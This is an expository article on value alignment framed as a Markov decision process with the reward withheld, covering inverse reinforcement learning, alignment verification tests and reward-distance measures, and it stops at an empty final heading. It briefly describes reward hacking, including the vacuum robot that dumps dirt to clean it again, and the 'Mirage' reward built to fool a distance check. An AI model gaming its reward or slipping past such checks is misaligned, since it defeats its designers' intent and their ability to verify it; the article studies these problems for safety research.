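# Value alignment as a Markov decision process with the reward function withheld

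## A decision problem with the reward left out

Value alignment is the problem of getting an artificial agent to act as people want it to. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers and finds their definitions of the term diverse and often shallow, with some papers giving none. In one definition that is precise enough to treat mathematically, a machine must act well by a person's objective even though it does not know what that objective is.

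Researchers usually model value alignment as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An ordinary MDP includes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent does and so defines what counts as doing well. In the alignment problem, the agent knows which situations can arise, what it can do in them and what would follow, but it doesn't have the reward function. Instead, it has evidence from what a person did, chose, corrected or wrote down. The person is called the teacher, and the teacher's undisclosed reward function is called the latent reward.

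### The parts of a Markov decision process

A courier robot, for example, carries parcels from a gate to a door. The paved path around the lawn takes three minutes, and the straight route across the grass takes one. The teacher dislikes waiting but dislikes damage to the lawn much more.

An MDP describes a task like this with six components. The *states* S are the situations the agent can be in, which for the courier are the gate, two points a minute apart along the path, and the door. The *actions* A are what the agent can do. At the gate the courier can take the path or the lawn, and once on the path it can only carry on. The *transition probabilities* T give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. The courier's moves always succeed, but actions in an MDP can fail. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) tested its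 method on simulated grids where an action failed 30% of the time and produced a random move instead. A *starting distribution* ρ gives the chance of beginning in each state, and the courier always begins at the gate.

The word "Markov" means that, under T, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything about the past that matters has to be part of the state. If the courier's tenth crossing harmed the grass more than the first, the states would have to include the condition of the lawn.

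The *reward function* R assigns a number to each step. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) lists three common forms, in which the number depends on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the state, the action and the resulting state. The courier problem needs the second form, because the harm comes from the choice to cross. The teacher's reward is −a for every minute and a further −b for every lawn crossing, with a = 1 and b = 5.

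The last component is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Abbeel and Ng's grids use γ = 0.99, which reduces a reward a hundred steps away to about 37% of its original value. A discount factor below 1 keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end. The courier's trip lasts at most three minutes, so it needs no discounting (γ = 1).

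The *return* of a trajectory, meaning one complete run of states and actions, is the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

For the courier, the path returns −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and the lawn returns −1 − 5 = −6.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the average return from following it. The courier has only one real decision, so its policy is described by the probability p of taking the path. The value of that policy is −3p − 6(1 − p), or 3p − 6, which is highest at p = 1. Always taking the path is therefore the *optimal policy*, meaning that no other policy has a higher value. Larger problems can have several optimal policies.

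With all six components in place, finding an optimal policy is a matter of computation, though possibly a very large one, because the reward function already specifies what is wanted. If the teacher had minded the lawn less, with b = 1, the lawn would return −2 and beat the path. In general, the path is better whenever b is greater than 2a. The garden, the robot and the walking times are the same in both cases, so the change in R alone changes the right behaviour.

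### Taking the reward out

Abbeel and Ng used MDP\R, read "MDP without reward", to denote the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor that remain when the reward function R is removed. The notation is still in use. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), a paper on learning by imitation, uses a version of it for datasets that contain no rewards, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025) apply it to text generation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

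Abbeel and Ng used driving to explain why they removed the reward. A driver balances keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving well must put an exact weight on each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could supply the weights. They granted that the goal may be easy to state in English, perhaps as maximising "personal happiness", but it is hard to express happiness as a function of the model's states so that an algorithm can compute it. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

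Arora and Doshi give an example of where such adjusting starts. A car has to merge onto a congested motorway behind another car. A first attempt at a reward gives +1 when an action near the junction brings the two cars' speeds closer together, and −1 when it widens the gap between them. That covers slowing down to match the traffic, but leaves out the car behind and the need to keep a safe distance from the car in front. The designer can add a term for each, but has to weight every new term against all the others.

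A reward function with a missing term can also defeat its purpose. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a textbook case in which a vacuum robot has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. The best policy under this goal is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor. No proof about the program would catch the mistake, because the program meets its specification exactly and nobody has a second, formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

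Reward functions are still hard to specify. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), even expert practitioners commonly design them by trial and error and still run into reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The paper proposes a procedure for turning a task description into a reward function, but it still includes a step in which an oracle, possibly a human expert, supplies preferences.

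People often cannot write the reward down, but they can act on it, or at least recognise when one outcome is better than another. The formal problem relies on people being able to show what they want even when they cannot state it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who cannot give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score but can reliably say which of two responses is better.

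### The problem in full

Write R* for the teacher's latent reward and D for the data the teacher supplies. The problem is then:

*Given an MDP\R and data D from a teacher whose reward function is R\*, produce an output that does well by R\*.*

R* influences what the teacher does, and so affects D, but it is also the standard of success. The learner has D but not R*. In the courier's case, the learner has the map, the walking times and a record that the teacher took the path, but it lacks the numbers 1 and 5, which determine whether its output is any good.

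The teacher may not have an explicit reward function either. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) takes the human's reward function as the ground truth but allows it to be implicit, meaning that the person can answer questions about preferences or demonstrate actions without being able to write the function out. This makes success hard to measure outside a simulation, because a real driver or gardener has no written R* to score the result against. In a simulation, researchers can choose the rewards themselves. Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 blocks, gave most blocks a reward of zero and a few a random positive reward, and generated demonstrations from a policy that was optimal for those rewards. Their algorithm saw only the demonstrations, and they used the hidden rewards to score it.

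The problem as stated doesn't specify what the output should be, and papers define it differently. Abbeel and Ng sought a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under R*. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also defines a solution as a policy, but one whose behaviour matches the user's intentions. Arora and Doshi instead seek the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. This is a different test, because a reward function can explain the data and still be useless. For example, a reward function equal to zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the teacher might do.

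Arora and Doshi's version, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), is the older one. IRL infers rewards from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the idea, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first analysis of which reward functions make a given policy optimal, along with three algorithms for choosing among them. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to teach skills to machines and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng instead aimed for a learner that did well by the expert's reward, even if it never recovered that reward.

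The connection to AI safety came later. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote about the difficulty of "aligning" the values of powerful AI systems with human ones, giving the example of writing a utility function that covers an entire body of law, and suggested IRL as a possible way around it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a formal definition of "the value alignment problem" as a game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward but only the human knows it. McKinlay and colleagues think this paper is the likely source of the habit of treating value alignment as a matter of objective functions. The general subject had already been treated formally, first by Daniel Dewey in 2011 according to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

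The 2016 paper illustrates the problem with a robot that watches a person in the morning and infers that the person wants coffee. Nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself; its objective should be to maximise reward *for the human*, and it has to learn what that reward consists of. The paper also compares the problem with the one economists study between an employer and an employee. An employee has their own desires, so the employer has to design incentives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that in AI the trouble comes entirely from what the machine does not know, since designers who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. That holds inside the formal model, where an agent pursues whatever reward it has. The MDP\R formulation does not address whether a trained system would do so.

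### How data stand in for a reward

The fact that the teacher took the path says nothing about a or b until the learner assumes some connection between what the teacher wants and what the teacher does. The usual form for the assumption is a *likelihood*, written P(D | R): the probability that a teacher with reward function R would have produced the data D. A learner with a likelihood can score every candidate reward function by how well it predicts the data. If it also has prior probabilities P(R) for the candidates, Bayes' rule combines the two:

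P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

The simplest likelihood assumes a teacher who always picks the best option, so each choice rules out some reward functions. Taking the path rules out every reward function with b less than 2a. But real teachers make mistakes. If this one crossed the lawn on Monday and took the path on Tuesday, both choices would have to be optimal, and only reward functions with b exactly equal to 2a would remain.

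Most work therefore assumes a teacher who tends towards better options without always finding the best. In the *noisy-choice model*, also called Boltzmann-rational, the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. For an option c from a set C,

P(c | R) = exp(β · G(c)) / Σ exp(β · G(c′)), summing over every c′ in C,

where G(c) is the return, under R, of the behaviour that option c stands for. The parameter β measures how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random. As β grows, the probability of anything but the best option shrinks towards zero and the model turns back into the constraints above.

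With β = 1, the courier's teacher takes the path with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.95. Suppose the learner knows that a = 1 and starts with even odds between b = 5 and b = 0, where b = 0 means the teacher doesn't care about the lawn. If b = 0, the lawn returns −1 and the path −3, so the teacher would take the path with a probability of only 0.12. After seeing the teacher take the path once, the learner should therefore assign a probability of about 0.89 to b = 5. The result depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the teacher takes the path with probability 0.57 if b = 5 and 0.45 if b = 0, so the same observation raises the learner's probability for b = 5 only from 0.50 to 0.56.

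Statisticians and psychologists used the formula for paired comparisons and choice behaviour in the 1950s, long before IRL. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it came into IRL in 2007 and 2008. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a justification for it. Suppose we know only that the teacher's chosen option falls short of the best by some amount ε on average. The noisy-choice model is then the distribution that assumes the least beyond that, and a larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. This is a good argument for using the model when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow the pattern.

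The larger contribution of that paper is to show how many kinds of data fit the one formula. Jeon and colleagues call a piece of human behaviour a *reward-rational choice* if a modeller can supply two things for it: the set of options the person was choosing from, and a *grounding*, which translates each option into something the robot might do. The second is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and a push on a robot's arm is not a trajectory. Four kinds of data look like this in the courier's garden:

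| Data | Options | What each option stands for | For the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the teacher could have shown | That trajectory | The teacher walks from gate to door by the path |
| Pairwise comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory | The teacher sees both routes and prefers the path |
| Correction | Every push the teacher could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly by that push | The teacher nudges the robot off the grass |
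| Hand-written proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does under it in the training environment | The designer writes "−1 per minute" |

With the courier's two routes, a demonstration and a comparison have the same likelihood, but with more routes the likelihoods differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach a goal in a room with a rug. A comparison between two trajectories that both end at the goal can rule out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration is a choice from all possible trajectories, including those that never reach the goal, so it also counts against reward functions under which reaching the goal is bad. However, nobody observes the full set of options, so the modeller has to guess it. If the teacher believed the lawn was fenced off, for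 example, taking the path doesn't show a preference for avoiding the lawn.

Corrections are harder to ground because a push moves the robot at one moment, and the learner has to infer the whole trajectory the teacher wanted. Jeon and colleagues describe a method that keeps the start and end points fixed and spreads the displacement smoothly over the rest of the motion. It then compares the result with the trajectories that other pushes would have produced. Here too, all the options end in the same place, so the learner can infer how to travel from a correction, but not where to go.

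The proxy reward is the least obvious case, since a written reward looks like the thing that was missing. Suppose the designer wrote "−1 per minute" while testing the courier at a site with paved paths and no grass. A robot that takes the formula literally will cross the garden's lawn, because it counts −1 for the lawn and −3 for the path, and its latent return will be −6. A robot can instead interpret the formula as one the designer chose over other formulas because it worked well at the test site. A term for lawns would have changed nothing there, so its absence is no evidence that the designer is indifferent to lawns. This robot learns that each minute lowers the reward and stays uncertain about b.

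The same treatment extends to things people never meant as teaching. If an unworn carpet lies between a robot and its goal, people have presumably been walking round it, and the robot can infer that it should too. Standing still would literally satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a robot that considers what else the speaker could have said can see that someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues think that many forms of feedback will fit this treatment, but they do not expect all of them to.

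Once each kind of data has a likelihood, the learner can combine them by multiplying the likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind, if the observations are independent given the reward function. One demonstration of the path gave odds of about 8 to 1 for b = 5 over b = 0. A comparison in favour of the path, with the same β, raises them to about 64 to 1. The comparison adds much less evidence if the teacher prefers the path only to be consistent with yesterday's walk, because the two observations are then not independent. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, and comparisons became more informative once the robot had a rough idea of the reward. *MAVRL* (2026) is a more recent method for learning reward functions from multiple feedback types.

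After using a likelihood to turn data into beliefs about R*, the learner still has to produce an output. The output can be a policy, which succeeds if it loses little or nothing under R* compared with the best policy available or, by Abbeel and Ng's more modest test, compared with the expert, who need not be optimal. It can also be a reward function for someone to optimise later, which succeeds if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under R*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an agent that stays uncertain among a range of reward functions and keeps learning about them from the human while it acts. The remaining view is that the problem is badly posed, because neither one person nor a group has a single reward function that could be withheld.

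## What makes a policy or a reward function aligned

A courier that crosses the lawn on one trip in ten does worse than the teacher would like. Whether it counts as aligned depends on how much loss the definition tolerates, and Brown and colleagues write that tolerance into theirs. They call a policy π *ε-value aligned* if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V(π, s) ≤ ε

Here V(π, s) is the average return, under the teacher's reward, of starting in s and following π, and V*(s) is the highest average return any policy can get from s. The difference is the policy's *regret*. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

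The best policy earns −3 starting from the gate. A courier that takes the lawn 10% of the time earns 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−6) = −3.3, so its regret there is 0.3. On the path it has only one action, so its regret is zero. This policy is aligned for ε = 0.5 and misaligned for ε = 0.1. The tolerance is meaningful only in the teacher's units. With a = 1 per minute, a regret of 0.3 is as bad as 18 seconds of extra waiting.

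The definition is strict because it must hold in every state. Suppose one trip in a hundred starts from a shed, and the courier's actions from there reduce the value to the teacher by 20. The average loss over all trips is 0.2, but the courier does not meet the definition for any ε below 20.

### Rewards that fit and rewards that suffice

Brown and colleagues distinguish two sets of reward functions. The *consistent reward set* of a policy, which comes from Ng and Russell's analysis of IRL, contains every reward function under which that policy is optimal. The *aligned reward set* of the teacher's reward R contains every reward function R′ whose optimal policies are all optimal under R too. This condition is written OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R), where OPT(R) is the set of policies that are optimal under R.

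A reward function R′ is consistent with the demonstrated policy if that policy is among the best under R′. Alignment requires that no other policy is among the best under R′ when it shouldn't be. The all-zero reward is consistent with every policy, but it is aligned only if the teacher doesn't care what the agent does.

In the courier's garden, a candidate reward gives −a′ per minute and −b′ per crossing. The teacher's walk along the path is consistent with any candidate where b′ ≥ 2a′, but alignment requires b′ > 2a′. When b′ = 2a′, both routes have the same return (−3 if a′ = 1 and b′ = 2), so an agent can cross the lawn on every trip and still be optimal under the candidate reward. Under the teacher's real reward, that agent has a regret of 3. The all-zero reward also satisfies b′ = 2a′.

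The aligned set also contains reward functions that get both of the teacher's wishes backwards. With a′ = −1 and b′ = −1, the courier earns a point for each minute it spends and another for trampling the grass. The path then returns 3 and the lawn 2, so the courier takes the path, and the reward is aligned by the definition.

### An aligned policy without an aligned reward, and the reverse

The rule "always take the path" is an aligned policy that involves no reward function. A designer could write it down or copy it from the teacher. An aligned reward function affects behaviour only when someone optimises it, and the resulting behaviour depends on how well they optimise it and in which environment.

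In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) found cases where a method learned a good policy but a bad reward. They used adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a reward function together, on a simulated maze in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Two versions of the method produced policies that scored −5.43 and −5.05 by the true reward, about the same as an agent trained on the true reward (−5.19). But new agents trained from scratch on the two learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable for the moves the original policies made but wrong for the moves an untrained agent makes.

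The optimiser can also fall short. Suppose a courier reward has a′ = 1 and b′ = 2.01, which makes it only just aligned. The path returns −3 and the lawn −3.01. An optimiser that stops once it is within 0.05 of the best return may settle on the lawn, which loses 0.01 under this reward and 3 under the teacher's. So the definition of an aligned reward guarantees nothing about nearly optimal policies, and most training produces nearly optimal policies at best.

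A change of environment can also break the link. If roadworks lengthen the path from three minutes to ten, the teacher, with a = 1 and b = 5, prefers the lawn (−6 against −10). A courier with a′ = 1 and b′ = 20 still takes the path and has a regret of 4, although its reward was aligned before the roadworks. Gleave and colleagues give a simpler example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns that A is best, then C, then B. The agent goes to A when it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it heads for C, the state the user likes least.

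### Testing an agent that already exists

Brown and colleagues mainly study *value alignment verification*, which they compare to a driving test. A tester receives a finished robot and wants a short list of questions that aligned robots pass and misaligned ones fail. This should take less work than learning the robot's reward, because the tester only needs to know whether the robot is aligned.

Their exact results rest on several assumptions. The robot is *rational*, meaning that it only takes actions that are optimal under some reward function R′. The tester knows the teacher's reward R. Both rewards are weighted sums of the same k features, which for the courier are the minutes spent and the crossings made (k = 2). The proofs also take the robot's answers at face value. Under these conditions, four kinds of question can establish exact alignment:

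| What the tester asks for | Number of questions | For the courier |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 | "What are a′ and b′?" |
| The reward of chosen steps | At most k | The reward of a minute on the path gives a′, and the reward of a crossing then gives b′ |
| The value the robot puts on states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to | Subtracting the value of the next state from the value of an action leaves the reward of that step |
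| Preferences between trajectories | Grows only logarithmically with the accuracy needed | "Do you prefer the path or the lawn?" |

The tester compares the answers with a region of weights that Brown and colleagues call the *aligned reward polytope*. Each pairing of an optimal action with a suboptimal one defines one edge of this region. For the courier, the path has feature counts of 3 minutes and 0 crossings and the lawn has 1 and 1, so the difference is (2, −1). The dot product of this difference and the weights (−a′, −b′) is b′ − 2a′, which must be positive. This is the same condition as before, but in this form a program can compute it once and apply it to any robot.

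Every robot inside the polytope is aligned, but some harmless robots lie outside it. If the garden had two equally good paths and a robot ranked one of them below the lawn, it would always take the other path and never touch the grass, but it would still be outside the polytope.

Watching what the robot does is a weaker test than any of these questions. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester knows nothing about how the robot chooses them. The courier that crosses the lawn 10% of the time has a 35% chance of staying off it on all ten test trips. It takes 44 trips to bring that chance below 1%, and a courier that crosses once in ten thousand trips would need far more. The tester sees only samples, whereas someone who could read the action probabilities in every state of a finite problem could determine whether the robot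 is exactly aligned. That is infeasible in the setting of *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), where the policy can depend on the entire history of the interaction and on any other information the agent has when it acts, and a test covers few of those histories.

Access to a system's internals doesn't necessarily help either. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding whether a feed-forward neural network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a property holds.

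### Two environments built for the purpose

All of this concerns a single environment, and the roadworks example shows why a tester would want to check alignment in others too. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build environments at will needs only two to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and the same teacher's reward.

The construction scales the teacher's reward so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. In every other state, the robot can stay where it is forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst, where it then stays. Let δ = ε(1 − γ)/2. In one environment, the tester sets α to R(s) − δ, slightly too low to justify the gamble, so an aligned robot should stay put in every state. In the other, the tester sets α to R(s) + δ, so the robot should always gamble. If a state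 is worth 0.6 to the teacher and δ is 0.05, the robot must turn down a 55% chance of the best state and accept a 65% chance. A robot that does both must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65 on its own scale. Rewards that agree to within δ everywhere can't produce a regret above ε. An error of δ per step changes a policy's value by at most δ/(1 − γ) = ε/2, and the regret can include this error twice, once for the policy the robot wrongly favours and once for the policy it wrongly passes over.

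The count of two queries understates how much the test asks for, since each query requires the robot's complete policy in an artificial world, with an answer for every state. The proof also divides by the spread between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that is indifferent between all states, which could pass both tests by luck. And the tester has to know R exactly, but in the alignment problem, nobody does. The theorem is best read as showing that verification needs much less information than learning. The known method for the related task of learning the reward needs a number of such queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

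### How the tests did in practice

In one of Brown and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent crosses an island to reach a green cell with a reward of 50. Ordinary cells have a reward of −1 and water cells −50. Two preference questions are enough to verify the alignment of any rational agent in this gridworld: whether it prefers finishing to wandering over more ordinary cells, and whether it prefers ordinary cells to water.

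They also generated random grids of different sizes and, for each, up to 50 agents with random reward functions, to see how many misaligned agents passed the tests. Asking for weights or preferences identified every misaligned agent. For robots that only reveal their actions, they tried three rules of thumb for choosing the states to test. Testing every state where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward required many redundant questions, and larger grids required more, even when the reward was no more complex. A machine teaching method that picks the most informative trajectories was nearly perfect with fewer questions. Testing only the states that define the polytope's edges took even fewer questions, but more misaligned agents passed.

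The driving experiment dropped the assumption that the tester can write down R. A program asked a simulated human to compare pairs of car trajectories and turned the answers into a test for other agents. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, distilled from 100 comparisons. Collecting more than 50 comparisons helped very little. With real human answers, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set of agents chosen to be roughly half aligned. The researchers answered the questions themselves. They also decided which agents were "really" aligned by looking at one optimal trajectory for each and judging whether it seemed reasonable. They call this method unjustified because it ignores the reward in states that a sensible driver seldom reaches. The 72% therefore measures agreement between two human judgements, neither of which is a ground truth.

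### How far a reward is from the right one

A yes-or-no definition classifies the courier reward with b′ = 2.01 as aligned and the one with b′ = 2 as misaligned, although the two are almost identical. A measure of how far a reward is from the teacher's would be more useful, ideally one that indicates how much regret to expect.

Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't measure alignment, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, leaves behaviour unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, which attaches a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The courier might get a bonus for reaching the halfway point and lose it again on leaving. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from one fixed by the starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same.

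Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both changes, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first replaces each reward with a standard version of itself:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over the draws. The added terms estimate what the states s and s′ pay out in general and take it off, which removes any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions:

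EPIC(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It can detect differences that don't show up in behaviour. On a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward that marks out a path with one that puts a cliff beside it. Both have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but the cliff reward favours a detour if the agent sometimes slips. EPIC gives a distance of 0.27 between them without running any agent.

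In the maze, the distance of a learned reward from the true one predicted how new agents would do, including in a second maze with the wall moved:

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
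| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, the last of these, to fool the measure. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The distances in the table use transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. With expert behaviour alone, Mirage's distance falls to 0.00005 because the expert never goes near the spot, but an agent trained on Mirage does find it. Any measure that treats the reward as a black box shares this weakness, since it can compare rewards only on the transitions sampled.

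Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R₁‖ · EPIC(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R₁‖ is the overall size of the reward, and K is at least 1 and grows as the sample covers the optimal policies' transitions less well. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is at least 1,600 times ‖R₁‖, so the guarantee is strong only when the distance is very small.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic objection. A reward function can have a large norm while the best and worst policies differ very little under it, for instance because the large rewards belong to transitions that never happen. A loss that is tiny compared with ‖R₁‖ may then be as large as the whole gap between the best and worst policies. The paper also shows that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

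Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), works in three steps. A function c removes shaping and also any difference in how a reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes. Dividing by a measure of size n removes scale. Then an ordinary distance m compares the results:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

A reward that c reduces to zero stays at zero. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the return under R₁ by at most a constant times d, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns under R₁. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. The upper bound covers all pairs of policies, so it also applies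 to an imperfect optimiser, which the definition of an aligned reward leaves out.

Brown and colleagues don't require the agent's reward to rank all policies as the user's does. By their standard, the agent that learned the ranking A, C, B has an aligned reward as long as A is reachable, even though its STARC distance from the user's reward is positive. The right standard depends on whether anyone expects the agent to fall short of the optimum.

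On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates ranked five hand-made rewards correctly, but they were too noisy for their values to be informative. A copy of the true reward that differed only by shaping got about 0.9, when the correct distance is 0, and the exact opposite of the true reward got 1.7.

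Unlike STARC, EPIC also doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it can be used to compare rewards before anyone knows where the agent will work. STARC's standard form also requires estimating the long-run value of states. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, argue that this loses some of the efficiency that direct comparison was meant to provide. They point out that EPIC also has trouble when data are sparse. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their alternative adds more averaging terms to handle the missing transitions.

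### When there are only preferences to go on

EPIC and STARC both need the true reward as one of their two inputs, which is available in a benchmark but not with a real teacher. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reward on a large set of human data and measuring distances from it. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's error. But nobody can measure that error when only preferences are available. Gleave and colleagues also propose comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster, which fails if the methods share a mistake.

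Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, drop the true reward and compare a candidate directly with a person's rankings. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* takes pairs of trajectories, or of probability distributions over trajectories, and checks whether the candidate's returns order each pair as the person did:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

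P is the number of pairs on which the reward's ranking matches the person's, and Q is the number on which the two rankings are opposite. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score ranges from −1 to 1. Rescaling the reward doesn't change it, and neither does potential shaping, provided that the two sides of each pair have the same starting distribution.

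In their driving example, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, while most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If these are the only options, the reward is still aligned in Brown and colleagues' sense, because both rankings put a safe trip first. Muslimani and colleagues consider that sense too narrow for agents that learn while deployed, because their behaviour before they reach the optimum also matters.

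Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. Each chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that must find food and water in a small grid, guided by a ranking of 12 trajectories. With only the reward functions to look at, participants picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the score, and to 95% with an added chart. They also reported a lower mental workload. The ranking came from the task's performance measure, not a real expert, so the preferences contained no human error. The researchers warn that the score may mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

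In a harder follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, using one researcher's real judgements of video clips. Six saw the coefficient after every change, while the other five saw only the returns from which it is computed. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the first group and 20% for the second. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 points. Practitioners who saw the coefficient made only slightly fewer adjustments to the weights, averaging 44 compared with 50 for the others.

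This led the same team to train reward functions to maximise a smooth version of the score. Rewards learned this way matched or beat those from the usual training method, but scoring well on the pairs did not make them as good as the true reward. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on the learned rewards averaged a return of about 1,011, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward.

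A reward with a perfect coefficient in effect passes Brown and colleagues' preference test, since each compared pair rules out the rewards that order it wrongly. How much a pass shows depends on which pairs are compared. If the user likes A best but compares only B with C, a reward that ranks B first, C second and A last scores a perfect 1 and sends the agent to the wrong place. Brown and colleagues get their guarantee by choosing pairs that determine the polytope, which requires the true reward or a good estimate of it. Without either, the coefficient can show that a reward is wrong about something but doesn't limit regret. It is still useful for discarding bad candidates. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) have a language model write many reward functions for a racing game, and use a simplified coefficient to decide which ones to train an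 agent on. The preferences there come mostly from another AI model that watches the races, so the score mostly measures agreement with that model.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) replaces the single true reward with a population of requirements. A test then has to establish that a system meeting a sample of these requirements will also meet unseen ones drawn from the same population. The paper's guarantees don't cover whether that population captures what people want.

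## The view that the output should be a policy

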